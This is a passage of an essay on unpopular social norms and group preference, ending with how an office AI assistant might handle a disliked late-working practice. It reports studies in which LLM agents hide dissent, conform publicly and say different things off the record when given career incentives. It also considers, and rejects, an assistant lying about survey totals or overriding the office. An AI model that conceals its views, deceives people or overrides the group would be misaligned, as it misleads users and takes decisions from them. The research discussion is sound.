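| Harvey | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| His wife | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Her mother | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Her father | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The family agreed on going to Abilene but disagreed about who would enjoy it. Mongin calls agreement without shared reasons "spurious unanimity" and argues that someone judging for the group should give it no weight. In his example, everyone in a poor, traditional country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbor. Some want it because they expect it to end the old way of life. The others expect it to add a little convenience without threatening that way of life, and they would presumably oppose the bridge if they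 accepted the first group's forecast.

An outsider can reject a unanimous judgment without thinking that anyone has reasoned badly. Mongin illustrates this with an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose 10 percent are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. They then say whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew a white ball will see a 90 percent chance that the other person drew a black one, and will answer "odd". If both answer "odd", an observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the total is two, which is even.

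Similarly, someone who heard each member of Harvey's family privately admit "I'm only going for the others" would know that nobody wanted to go. Mongin adds that if the two people with the urn heard each other's answers, both would change their minds. Harvey's family did the same, but only after they got home and told each other they hadn't wanted to go.

Even a unanimous and well-informed private view may not be the group's view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* describes a philosophy department whose members all privately think that eating meat is immoral but are afraid to say so. We would hesitate to say that the department believes this, since it has taken no position. But someone ordering lunch for the department would benefit from knowing what the members privately think. So a group can have no official view on a practice even when ending it would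 suit everyone.

### When only most object, or people want to fit in

The unanimity argument does not apply when most, but not all, members object. Suppose seven workers rate the late evenings at −2 and three rate them at +5. A majority vote would end the evenings, but the ratings add up to −14 + 15 = +1, which is a reason to keep them.

The American students who used Instagram showed the opposite conflict over a campus-wide shutdown. A majority vote among them would have kept the platform, but the sum of the values they put on it favored removing it. So whether the group prefers a shutdown depends on whether we only count people or also weigh how strongly they feel.

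A compromise can sometimes restore unanimity. If the three workers who enjoy the evenings can stay while the others leave without penalty, all ten may prefer that to the current arrangement. But it won't work if the three enjoy the evenings only when everyone stays.

A wish to fit in complicates the argument, but workers who have it can still all prefer to leave together. Suppose each of ten workers loses 2 points by staying for the evening and gains 3 from doing the same as everyone else. If all ten stay, each ends up with +1. If all ten go home, each gets +3. Each worker still has a reason to stay while the others do, because leaving alone would bring 0.

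The result changes if the 3 points come from getting through the evenings together. Going home at six would not create that closeness, so everyone prefers to keep the evenings, like the worker who valued the reputation the evenings earned for the team. People in both offices would report the same dislike if they were asked only whether they enjoy working late.

### When a procedure overrules everyone

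Sometimes a group has a good reason to reach a conclusion that none of its members accepts. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) describes an imaginary company whose employee-owners must decide whether to give up a pay raise to fund protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the protection would work, and they can bear the loss of pay.

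| | Serious danger? | Effective protection? | Bearable loss? | Give up the raise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each worker rejects a different one of the three premises, so all of them would vote against the sacrifice. But each premise has a two-to-one majority, and together the premises imply that the company should make the sacrifice. If the workers vote on the premises and accept the conclusion that follows, the company will adopt a policy that all of them oppose.

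Pettit argues that a group might decide this way because a group with a purpose has to make judgments over time, and earlier ones limit what it can consistently decide later. Suppose a political party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defense. If it takes a fresh vote in September on other spending, a majority may favor an increase there too, which would make the party's positions inconsistent even though each member's own views are consistent. To avoid ridicule and remain credible, the party must often let its past decisions settle new questions, whatever most members now think. Pettit and the political theorist Christian List have argued more generally that a group cannot guarantee both consistency and full responsiveness to its members' views.

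Pettit does not expect this consistency of every collection of people. Polls may show that the public wants both lower taxes and more spending, but nobody can reasonably criticize the public for this as they would a political party. The guests at a student party likewise have no common program or past decisions that they are expected to act consistently with. If they keep up a drinking norm, they did not arrive at it by reasoning as a group.

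Harvey's family is a closer comparison, since Pettit counts friends arranging a holiday as a group with a purpose. Suppose the family had voted on whether each person would enjoy the trip. Given the beliefs in the table, they would have voted three to one for "yes" on all four questions and gone to Abilene. So voting on premises does not by itself make a decision authoritative.

The workers' votes deserve more respect because all three workers know something about the danger, the equipment and their company's finances, so two of them may well be right where the third is wrong. But when the family votes on whether Harvey would enjoy the trip, only Harvey really knows, and the other three outvote him.

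The workers also agreed on how to decide before they knew the result. Pettit allows that members can endorse a procedure without voting for it, if everyone knows they could object or leave and they choose not to. Silence cannot count as endorsement in a group that punishes people for objecting. Because the workers' decision rests on stated premises, they can reconsider it if an engineer shows that the protection does not work. Someone who stays late out of politeness or fear gives colleagues no stated reason to examine.

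Pettit's procedure also depends on honest votes. Moen points out in *Redundant Group Agency* that members often have an incentive to misstate their beliefs about one question to win on another that matters more to them. Worker A, for example, could block the sacrifice by falsely claiming that the loss of pay is unbearable. The premise that the loss is bearable would then fail by two votes to one, and the company would officially hold a view that most of its workers privately reject. Moen argues that when members misstate their beliefs in this way, treating the group as an agent does not help us predict its behavior.

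### Whose interests are at stake?

Even an honest and careful procedure may not justify overruling everyone. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, considers cases in which all members already know one another's opinions. Two business partners can invest in a project that returns ten times their money if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. One partner thinks the first event has a 90 percent chance and the second 10 percent, while the other thinks the reverse. Both therefore put the chance of success at 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percent, and expect to get back 90 cents for each dollar.

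If they average their estimates for each event, they get 50 percent for both, which makes the chance of success 25 percent and the expected return $2.50 for each dollar. Nehring argues that partners with their own money at stake should still follow their unanimous judgment and not invest, because people have some right to make mistakes about their own interests. But if the two are trustees managing a child's money, their opinions matter only as evidence about what is good for the child, and they may be justified in investing.

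This distinction counts against the premise vote in Pettit's example. The three workers who would lose the pay are also the ones who face the danger, so it seems wrong to force on them a sacrifice that none of them wants. The case for the premise vote would be stronger if they were deciding on the safety of apprentices who had no vote.

Office workers who stay late are mostly like the partners, so their unanimous wish to stop should count for a lot. Parents who bind their daughters' feet are more like the trustees, because the girls suffer the harm. Even sincere support from every parent would not settle whether the practice should continue.

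A stricter voting rule can sometimes avoid the conflict. Suppose there are three premises, and each needs support from more than two-thirds of the members to pass. If all three pass, fewer than a third of the members reject each one, so at least one member accepts all three and therefore the conclusion. But Nehring proved that this does not always work. If a decision depends on at least five premises, and no single premise is necessary or sufficient for it, then any rule for voting on the premises separately can overrule a unanimous group, unless it lets one member decide everything. Mongin (2008) found a related impossibility in the logic of group judgments and attributed it to the requirement that a group preserve its members' unanimous judgments.

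### What members openly accept

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert bases a group's attitudes on what its members openly commit themselves to. *Collective preferences, obligations, and rational choice* (Gilbert, 2001) allows for a family whose members each prefer something other than what the family prefers. Townsend describes another of Gilbert's examples, in which Mark asserts that a defensive war is justified and Roz agrees. Gilbert holds that "we believe this" can be true of the pair even if neither personally believes it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a joint commitment creates obligations, can bind people who entered it under coercion, and ends only when everyone agrees to end it. On this view, Harvey's family did want to go to Abilene once all four had said yes, which explains why backing out would have felt like letting the others down. An objection published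 by Oxford University Press (2014) describes a tobacco company whose directors all believe that smoking is harmful and agree to deny it publicly. On Gilbert's view the denial would be the company's belief, but it looks more like a lie. Unpopular norms raise the same problem, because the view cannot distinguish a group that likes a practice from one whose members have all agreed to pretend they do.

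### Correcting mistakes before asking

A more promising approach is to ask what members would prefer if they knew the relevant facts. By this test, Harvey's family did not want the trip, since they would all have stayed home.

Knowing the facts is not enough to change what people do in a coordination failure, so we again have to ask whether they would rather all stay or all go home.

Deciding which facts are relevant is harder. A critic of a practice could keep "correcting" the group's members until they wanted what the critic wanted. Mongin suggests a limit. He argues that someone who judges for a group should be "non-creative", relying only on what members want and why they want it. If a worker stays because she thinks leaving would offend her colleagues, she needs to know whether it would. If she stays because she loves the work, research on the benefits of leisure may interest her, but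 she has made no mistake by giving it little weight. Nehring's point about the right to make mistakes is also a reason to give people the facts and ask them again, instead of deciding for them what they would say.

Sometimes a group could either want a practice or not want it, and its members' beliefs about one another would be correct in both cases. Suppose guests at a party enjoy singing only if they think that most of the others sincerely enjoy it. If they learn that nobody does, they will all want to stop. But if they had all believed that the others enjoyed it, they would have enjoyed it too, and their belief would have been true. A survey taken on a night when nobody enjoyed the singing could record that accurately, but it would not show whether the same guests could enjoy it together.

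### When people have come to like the practice

Better information has little effect on someone who at first pretended to like a practice and now does like it, as may have happened to some of the Princeton men. Suppose a worker rates the late evenings at −2 in her first month and at +1 after a year, because she has made friends there. She no longer misunderstands anything about the evenings or her colleagues.

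Her preference began with social pressure, but that alone is not a reason to dismiss it. Many adults are glad that their parents made them practice the piano. Still, we can ask whether she would like the evenings if she learned that the people who first pressed her to stay had been pretending too. We can also ask whether she would like going home at six just as much after doing it for a year. If so, her rating mostly reflects what she is used to.

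Ten such workers would vote to keep the late evenings. If the practice had never started, the same ten would vote against introducing it, and neither vote would rest on a mistake. The group now seems to want the practice, but that gives the workers only a weak reason to impose it on newcomers, who would first dislike it for months. Mongin notes that tastes carry little weight by themselves, since preferring books to gymnastics does not show that someone should give up exercise. The workers' taste for working late with friends is a reason to let them do it, but not to penalize those who leave.

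We have more reason to doubt that people want a practice when they have never had an alternative. In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. A woman who has never been free to work outside the home may likewise sincerely prefer to stay there. She may be right about what suits her, but neither she nor anyone else has seen how she would feel with a real choice. We would learn more by letting her try a job than by asking her again.

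### When belonging matters more

Some people dislike a norm but accept it because they want to belong to the group. For example, a resident of a vegetarian housing cooperative might most like to live there and cook meat. If she stays despite the rule, that shows only that she would rather follow it than live elsewhere. The other residents would be wrong to take her staying as support for the rule.

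But she may be wrong to think that she would be better off without the rule. If eight of the ten residents feel as she does, they can drop it and still enjoy one another's company. If only two do, the other eight might move out once people started frying bacon, so she might not be able to drop the rule and keep their company. She would then have a good reason to support the rule, even though she would break it if there were no consequences. How she would act in private is therefore an incomplete guide to what she wants for the house.

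### When nobody notices the benefits

Members can also know one another's views and still be wrong about the practice. Suppose the staff of a hospital ward all dislike a meeting held at the end of each shift, know that everyone else dislikes it too, and vote unanimously to stop holding it. Suppose also that the meeting prevents two medication errors a month, which nobody has noticed because errors that never happen leave no record. The staff's preference for ending the meeting is then not fully informed.

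*Weighing goods* (Broome, 1991) calls the Pareto principle "an ill-begotten hybrid" because it tries to link people's preferences with the general good. Broome thought that preferences could bear on what should come about, as in a democracy, and that the good of individuals could bear on the general good, but that the principle mixes the two. Mongin makes a similar point by describing someone who prefers to keep smoking even though stopping would be better for them overall. The staff's vote may give them the authority to end the meeting, but it does not show that ending it would be good for them. It shows even less about what would be good for the patients, for whom they act as trustees.

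Defenders of any unpopular practice can claim that it has hidden benefits, so they should have to say who benefits and what would go wrong without it. The ward could suspend the meeting for a month while a pharmacist checks every prescription and counts the errors before they reach a patient. If errors rise, the staff may vote to bring the meeting back, and they would then have an informed preference for it even though they still find it tedious.

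## Should an AI follow the practice or help the group change it?

Suppose the ten-person office gets an AI assistant that schedules meetings, drafts messages and answers new employees' questions. A newcomer asks it when people usually go home. Then the manager asks it to write a short reminder to a colleague who has left at six twice this week. The newcomer needs only a fact, but the reminder would help enforce a practice that the whole office may dislike.

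Almost everything the assistant can observe suggests that the office's workers like staying late. Calendars show people at their desks until eight, and the group chat is full of jokes about anyone who leaves early. Workers who object have kept quiet, so the records don't show their objections.

### What a system learns from watching people

Many AI researchers infer what people want from what they choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common model for doing this, called Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people usually, but not always, pick the option they expect to be better:

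P(choice) ∝ exp(*β* × expected value)

The higher *β* is, the more reliably people choose the better option. Suppose *β* is 1, and a worker who misjudges the others values staying at −2 and expects −4 if she leaves. The model predicts that she will stay on 88 percent of evenings. A system that watched her for long enough could correctly infer the 2-point difference, but it would see the same behavior from a colleague who fears no penalty and likes staying 2 points more than going home. Their behavior would differ only if the penalty disappeared. The fearful worker would then stay on 12 percent of evenings, while her colleague would still stay on 88 percent.

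Listening to people has similar limits. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) points out that people rarely state their full ranking of the options and instead just say how things are done around here.

Developers also train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, raters mostly judge whether an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness, rather than saying what they want for themselves. A rater might accept a polite reminder to stay late as a proper office message and still hate staying late.

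Leibo and colleagues define a norm as behavior encouraged by a society's conventional patterns of approval and disapproval. By that definition, the late evenings are a norm even if everyone who enforces them is pretending. Leibo and colleagues do not assume that appropriate behavior is good, and they cite the Princeton drinking research as a case where it harms the people who engage in it. They also note that avoiding political talk can hide how unpopular an authoritarian regime is.

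A system can become very good at following norms without learning whether anyone wants them. *Reading the Room* (2026) tests whether language models can pick up 48 arbitrary norms, such as writing more than 400 words, just by interacting with a community that enforces them. A model could get a perfect score even if every member of the community hated long messages.

### Rules that look pointless

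An assistant could make the opposite mistake and ignore any practice that seems useless. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, illustrate this with the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. They also smoke the feathers and keep the arrows warm, though neither seems to make the arrows fly better. A robot that skipped these steps would make good arrows but break the community's rules. The one man who makes his arrows differently, very long and with bright feathers, is mocked and does not socialize with the rest of the village.

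Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule "silly" if following it gives nobody else a direct material benefit, however much it means to the people who follow it. They argue that such rules can be useful because they let members see how willing the others are to punish violations. Someone who sees neighbors enforce a dress code has some reason to expect them to act against a thief too.

They tested the idea on simulated groups of 100 agents. In an interaction under an important rule, an agent gained 1 point if a bystander was willing to punish violations and lost 1 if not. Interactions under silly rules didn't carry these gains or losses, but they showed whether the bystander was a punisher. In one test, 60 percent of agents were punishers, enough to make membership worthwhile, but the agents had become unsure of this. When 90 percent of interactions involved silly rules, about three-quarters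 of the groups still existed after 250 time steps, with about 50 members on average. With fewer silly rules, even the groups that survived lost most of their members. When the share of punishers had in fact dropped to 40 percent, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members.

These benefits depended on enforcement taking very few points from members. Otherwise stable groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly when members lost just 0.02 points per interaction by signaling a willingness to punish. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) later applied the idea to agents that learn how to comply and enforce.

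A dress code might be a small enough burden to pass this test, but taking two hours of every worker's evening would not. The late evenings may also be a poor signal of whether workers would enforce other rules. The simulated punishers enforced every rule alike, but an office worker who nags colleagues about leaving early only to look committed might do nothing about a faked expense claim.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that an AI may treat every rule it sees enforced as equally valuable. If a worker has to collect a sick child at six, the assistant should recognize that the rule about staying late matters less than the rule about securing client files. The researchers leave open whether an AI should help enforce silly rules at all.

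### Do AI agents speak up?

The ten workers might each have an AI agent, and the agents might settle the schedule among themselves. If the agents hide their users' objections in order to get along, the evenings will continue.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, a study from August 2026, tested something close to this in 100 invented scenarios, such as an order to return to the office five days a week. Each scenario had 20 agents, 16 of them prompted with a private belief against the policy and four with a belief in favor. The agents first stated their views in private and then held two rounds of group discussion. Next, one dissenter admitted in a message to having serious concerns and asked whether anyone else felt the same way, and two more rounds followed.

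Between 64 and 94 percent of the dissenters conformed in public, depending on which of eight models ran the agents. The average was 90 percent in workplace scenarios and 78 percent in political ones. A reversal was defined as a rise in public opposition of more than 30 percentage points after the dissenting message. Reversals occurred in 48 percent of scenarios with GPT-4o and in 26 percent or less with each of the other seven models, including Kimi-K2.7, which had none.

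Dissenting agents also underestimated how much of the group agreed with them. In the three models tested for this, they guessed after the discussion that 42 to 66 percent of the group privately opposed the policy, when the true figure was 80 percent. Simply announcing that figure did not work very well, judging by the share of scenarios with a reversal.

| What the dissenter said | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Kimi-K2.7 |
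|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I have concerns. Am I the only one?" | 14% | 48% | 9% | 0% |
| Several people had privately shared these concerns | 10% | 64% | 47% | 0% |
| An anonymous poll had found 80 percent opposed | 8% | 25% | 36% | 0% |

The other agents had only one speaker's word for the poll, which may be why the poll did worse than a vaguer hint. Sheshanarayana and colleagues got better results by showing agents the others' actual private decisions. Qwen-2.5-7B, whose accuracy had fallen the most, then recovered completely. But those decisions also contained clues to the right answer, and Llama-3.1-8B became slightly less accurate after seeing them.

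The August study has serious limits. The agents' beliefs came from a prompt, which also told dissenters to share their thoughts "while fitting in" and explained why the others seemed to agree. Removing both left conformity at 52 to 92 percent, and the study concludes that conformity emerges from the interaction itself. That conclusion is too strong, because the prompts apparently still described who was behind the policy, in a passage written to make dissent socially risky. They also still labeled the agent's view a "private belief", and an agent playing that role might reasonably keep the belief private.

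The scoring may also exaggerate conformity. A program searched for keywords such as "oppose" or "makes sense" and counted neutral remarks as conforming, so an agent that only asked when the policy would start would have been scored as going along with it. However, human readers who checked 100 scenarios found conformity in 70 percent, compared with the program's 58 percent, so bad keyword matching probably did not create the result.

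Agents can hold back without being told to fit in. Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, had pairs of agents discuss decisions such as a promotion, and recorded what each said publicly and off the record. One agent's public and off-the-record answers normally differed about 3 percent of the time. When the researchers gave that agent a reason not to oppose the other, such as a risk to its career, the rate rose to roughly 40 percent overall, with Gemini 3.1 Pro above 90 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 9 percent. The researchers do not claim that the off-the-record answers are what the models believe.

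Secrecy also affects how agents vote. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked six models to vote on displaying an apple or a banana, after telling them that the people they had asked preferred the other fruit. Four models conformed more when they voted under their own names, and five did when the vote would affect how others evaluated them.

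Other results make it hard to generalize about how far agents conform, or what happens to their original view when they do. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models which reliably solve a task went along with a wrong group only 10.4 percent of the time, about a third as often as the people in Asch's experiment. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that in three of four models, agents that had yielded to a majority still internally represented the premise behind their first answer. By contrast, in *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), three planted agents kept repeating a false claim to seven others, which gave the false answer privately in 51.6 percent of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7 percent. An office that uses such agents should therefore write down what each worker wants before the agents start talking.

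*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* offers a formula for how much silence a discussion can survive. When an agent disagrees with the majority it sees, it hides its view with probability *c*, and an agent that hides its view adopts the majority's answer with probability *a*. Agents that speak openly and hear dissent move toward the right answer at a net rate *γ*. If only a few agents start out right, their number is multiplied in each round by

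1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*

This is greater than 1 only if *c* is below *γ*/(*γ* + *a*). With *γ* at 0.6 and *a* at 0.5, the truth can spread as long as agents hide their disagreement less than about 55 percent of the time. The agents hid it less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. How many workers in an office want to stop working late is a factual question, even if there may be no right answer to whether the office should work late.

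### What the office assistant could do

| Option | In the office | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Book evening meetings and write the reminder | Adds to the pressure on workers |
| Decline to enforce | Book the meetings but refuse to write the reminder | The evenings continue |
| Ask privately | Ask each worker whether they would rather all stay or all go home | Workers may not trust the assistant with the answer |
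| Publish anonymous totals | Tell everyone how many would rather all go home | Totals from ten people can expose individuals |
| Arrange a joint switch | Set a date for leaving at six once enough workers agree | Puts pressure on those who like the evenings |
| Override | Cancel everything after six | Replaces the group's pressure with the assistant's |

An assistant that writes the reminder removes most of the effort and awkwardness that deter some people from telling someone off, so it can do harm even though the manager could write the reminder anyway. In the 2005 grid model, a doubter with two enforcing neighbors had a one-in-three chance of joining in. If enforcement took no effort, the chance would be two in three, and even one enforcing neighbor could recruit a third of the doubters around it.

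Publishing the totals may be enough if the workers have misjudged one another. In a coordination failure, the assistant could also help them act together without exposing anyone if too few agree. It could ask each worker, "Would you go home at six if at least six others did?" It would announce a date only if at least seven said yes, since seven is the smallest number who gain by leaving together. If only four said yes, the others would learn that the plan had failed but not who had supported it.

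If the workers are in a prisoner's dilemma, the switch would last only if there were a penalty for staying, and the manager or the workers themselves should set it. If the workers turn out to like the evenings, the assistant should book the meetings.

AI can also help a group talk the question through. In a study published in *Science* in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people write their opinions on a public issue. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might support. Participants ranked the drafts and criticized the winner, and the model revised it. Participants generally preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided.

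The system could help our office because people write to it before they hear one another. But the study's participants had no power over one another's careers, and a statement designed for broad support might leave out the fact that eight of ten workers want to stop. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention this study among tools that might help people negotiate norms. They also describe related methods that collect principles from the public or revise proposals through repeated criticism, but caution that these were built for one type of AI system and still lack a general theory.

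Any such system should ask people to rank all the options. Suppose five workers would most like to leave at six and five at eight, and all ten would accept seven as their second choice. If they were asked only for their favorite, nobody would mention seven. Leibo and colleagues show how a system that collects only favorites can miss this kind of compromise.

### The case for leaving the practice alone

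The assistant may be wrong about what the workers want. People are most likely to complain to it at ten to eight, when they are tired, and those who enjoy the evenings have no reason to mention them. Even a sincere complaint does not show that someone would vote to stop. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant does not assume it knows people's preferences with certainty.

This is a good argument against canceling the evening meetings. But it also counts against writing the reminder, which assumes that the office wants people to stay. If the assistant does not know whether it does, the best response is to ask.

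Like the hospital ward's meeting, the evenings may also have hidden benefits, such as conversations after six from which junior staff learn most of their job. The research on silly rules gives some support to this caution, but only where following the rule is a very small burden. Since this practice is so burdensome, the office could run the same kind of month-long trial.

A more serious worry is that the assistant would interfere in the group's own affairs. Leibo and colleagues reject the idea that a society has one hidden goal that an AI should discover and pursue. In their view, people live together despite deep disagreements because they share ways of settling conflicts, and an AI that looks for the "true" goal could impose one group's values on another. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes to avoid such domination by having AI systems approximate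 what the affected people would agree to. The danger grows with scale, because one model may serve thousands of offices, while a colleague who campaigns against late evenings affects only one.

But the workers never decided as a group to stay late, and the pressure that keeps them there also keeps anyone from proposing a vote. Leibo and colleagues observe that people can change how strangers are expected to behave by deliberately acting together, but not by acting alone. An assistant that helps the workers learn what they all want, and then does what they decide, gives them more control over their office.

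That reply is incomplete, because whoever chooses which practices to question has a good deal of influence over the answer. An assistant that kept surveying the workers about late evenings but never about the dull Monday meeting would be steering the office even if all its figures were accurate. It would be better for the workers to choose the questions.

### The case for helping the group change

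If the workers have misjudged one another, each would go home after learning the truth. An assistant that knows the truth and helps keep everyone at their desks acts against what they would want if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss designing AI to serve such informed preferences, but they see a limit to this approach because people's tastes can also change without any mistake on their part, sometimes because of an oppressive or addictive environment. If a worker has come to love the late evenings, no further fact will settle whether the assistant should serve her present taste or her earlier one. The assistant can give her the figures and let her decide.

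Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI should follow standards that the people affected have negotiated, or would accept if they negotiated, rather than whatever people enforce. Ten workers who all want to go home would not agree to a rule that keeps them at work, so staying late fails this test even though an observer would call it the norm.

The colleague who left at six also has a complaint, since a reminder from the manager could damage her career. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that also respects people other than its user and may refuse to harm them. They add that groups facing serious disagreement might give extra weight to those who could suffer most, or even all the weight to whoever objects most strongly.

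Taken literally, that last rule would let anyone who hated a norm enough veto it, even a useful norm like washing your own dishes. We also need to ask whether breaking the norm hurts anyone. Leaving at six hurts nobody if the workers have only misjudged one another. In the prisoner's dilemma, those who stay late hurt the others by making them look lazy, so the assistant could reasonably help enforce a rule against staying late.

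An AI should refuse to help with a practice that harms children, such as footbinding, and it doesn't need to survey the group first. Refusing is also a much smaller step than overriding the parents by deception or force, which would require the AI to be right about the situation and to have the authority to act on it.

### Who may reveal what the members think?

In a group this small, a total can reveal individual answers even without names. If the assistant reports that all ten workers want to stop, it reveals everyone's answer. If it reports nine, the one who disagreed knows how all the others answered, and the others may guess who disagreed. If it publishes a new total after someone joins the office, the change reveals the newcomer's answer. Announcing only whether at least seven agreed reveals less.

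Keeping a secret can also go wrong. In *Trilemma* (2026), AI agents for two employees, Alice and Carol, had to divide up two tasks. One meant working with Bob, whom both employees privately avoided because of past harassment, and the agents were told not to reveal anything their employee had shared in private. Of 140 agents, 135 tried to get the other task. When both agents in a pair did this, they typically stalled or promised that Alice or Carol would explain later, and nobody took the task with Bob. An office assistant that answers most questions freely but becomes vague about the late evenings could similarly reveal what people told it in private. It should refuse to discuss any private answers, even harmless ones.

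If the workers are in a coordination failure, the assistant might also be tempted to lie and announce that seven people had agreed to leave at six when only three had. If everyone believed this, the lie would be self-fulfilling, since all ten would leave and each would be 2 points better off. But the assistant would have used deception to make the workers' choice for them, and it could do the same in an office where four people loved staying late. Once the workers found out, they would also have no reason to believe the assistant when it reported a true total.

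The AI companies' published rules for their models support the same conclusion. Under Anthropic's constitution, its Claude models should not manipulate people and should respect their ability to reach their own conclusions. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, its models should not steer users toward the models' own agenda. Both rule out the false announcement, but neither clearly settles whether the assistant should bring up the late evenings when nobody has asked. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes the constitution's warning that rules can lead to poor outcomes "when followed rigidly", and argues that a model trained to use judgment should in principle cope better when norms change. But a model with more room for judgment can also more easily favor its own idea of a good office.

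Each worker should control what happens to their own answer, and someone who agrees to answer a question hasn't necessarily agreed to let others see the result. So before it asks anything, the assistant should say who will see the answers, what it will publish and under what conditions. Nobody, including a manager who dislikes the total, should be able to change those terms after the answers are in.

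The manager may also refuse to let a company tool run the survey. The assistant should not then run it in secret, though the workers are still free to hold their own poll. The assistant can still decline to write the reminder, and it can tell the newcomer that people usually stay until eight without adding that they like it.
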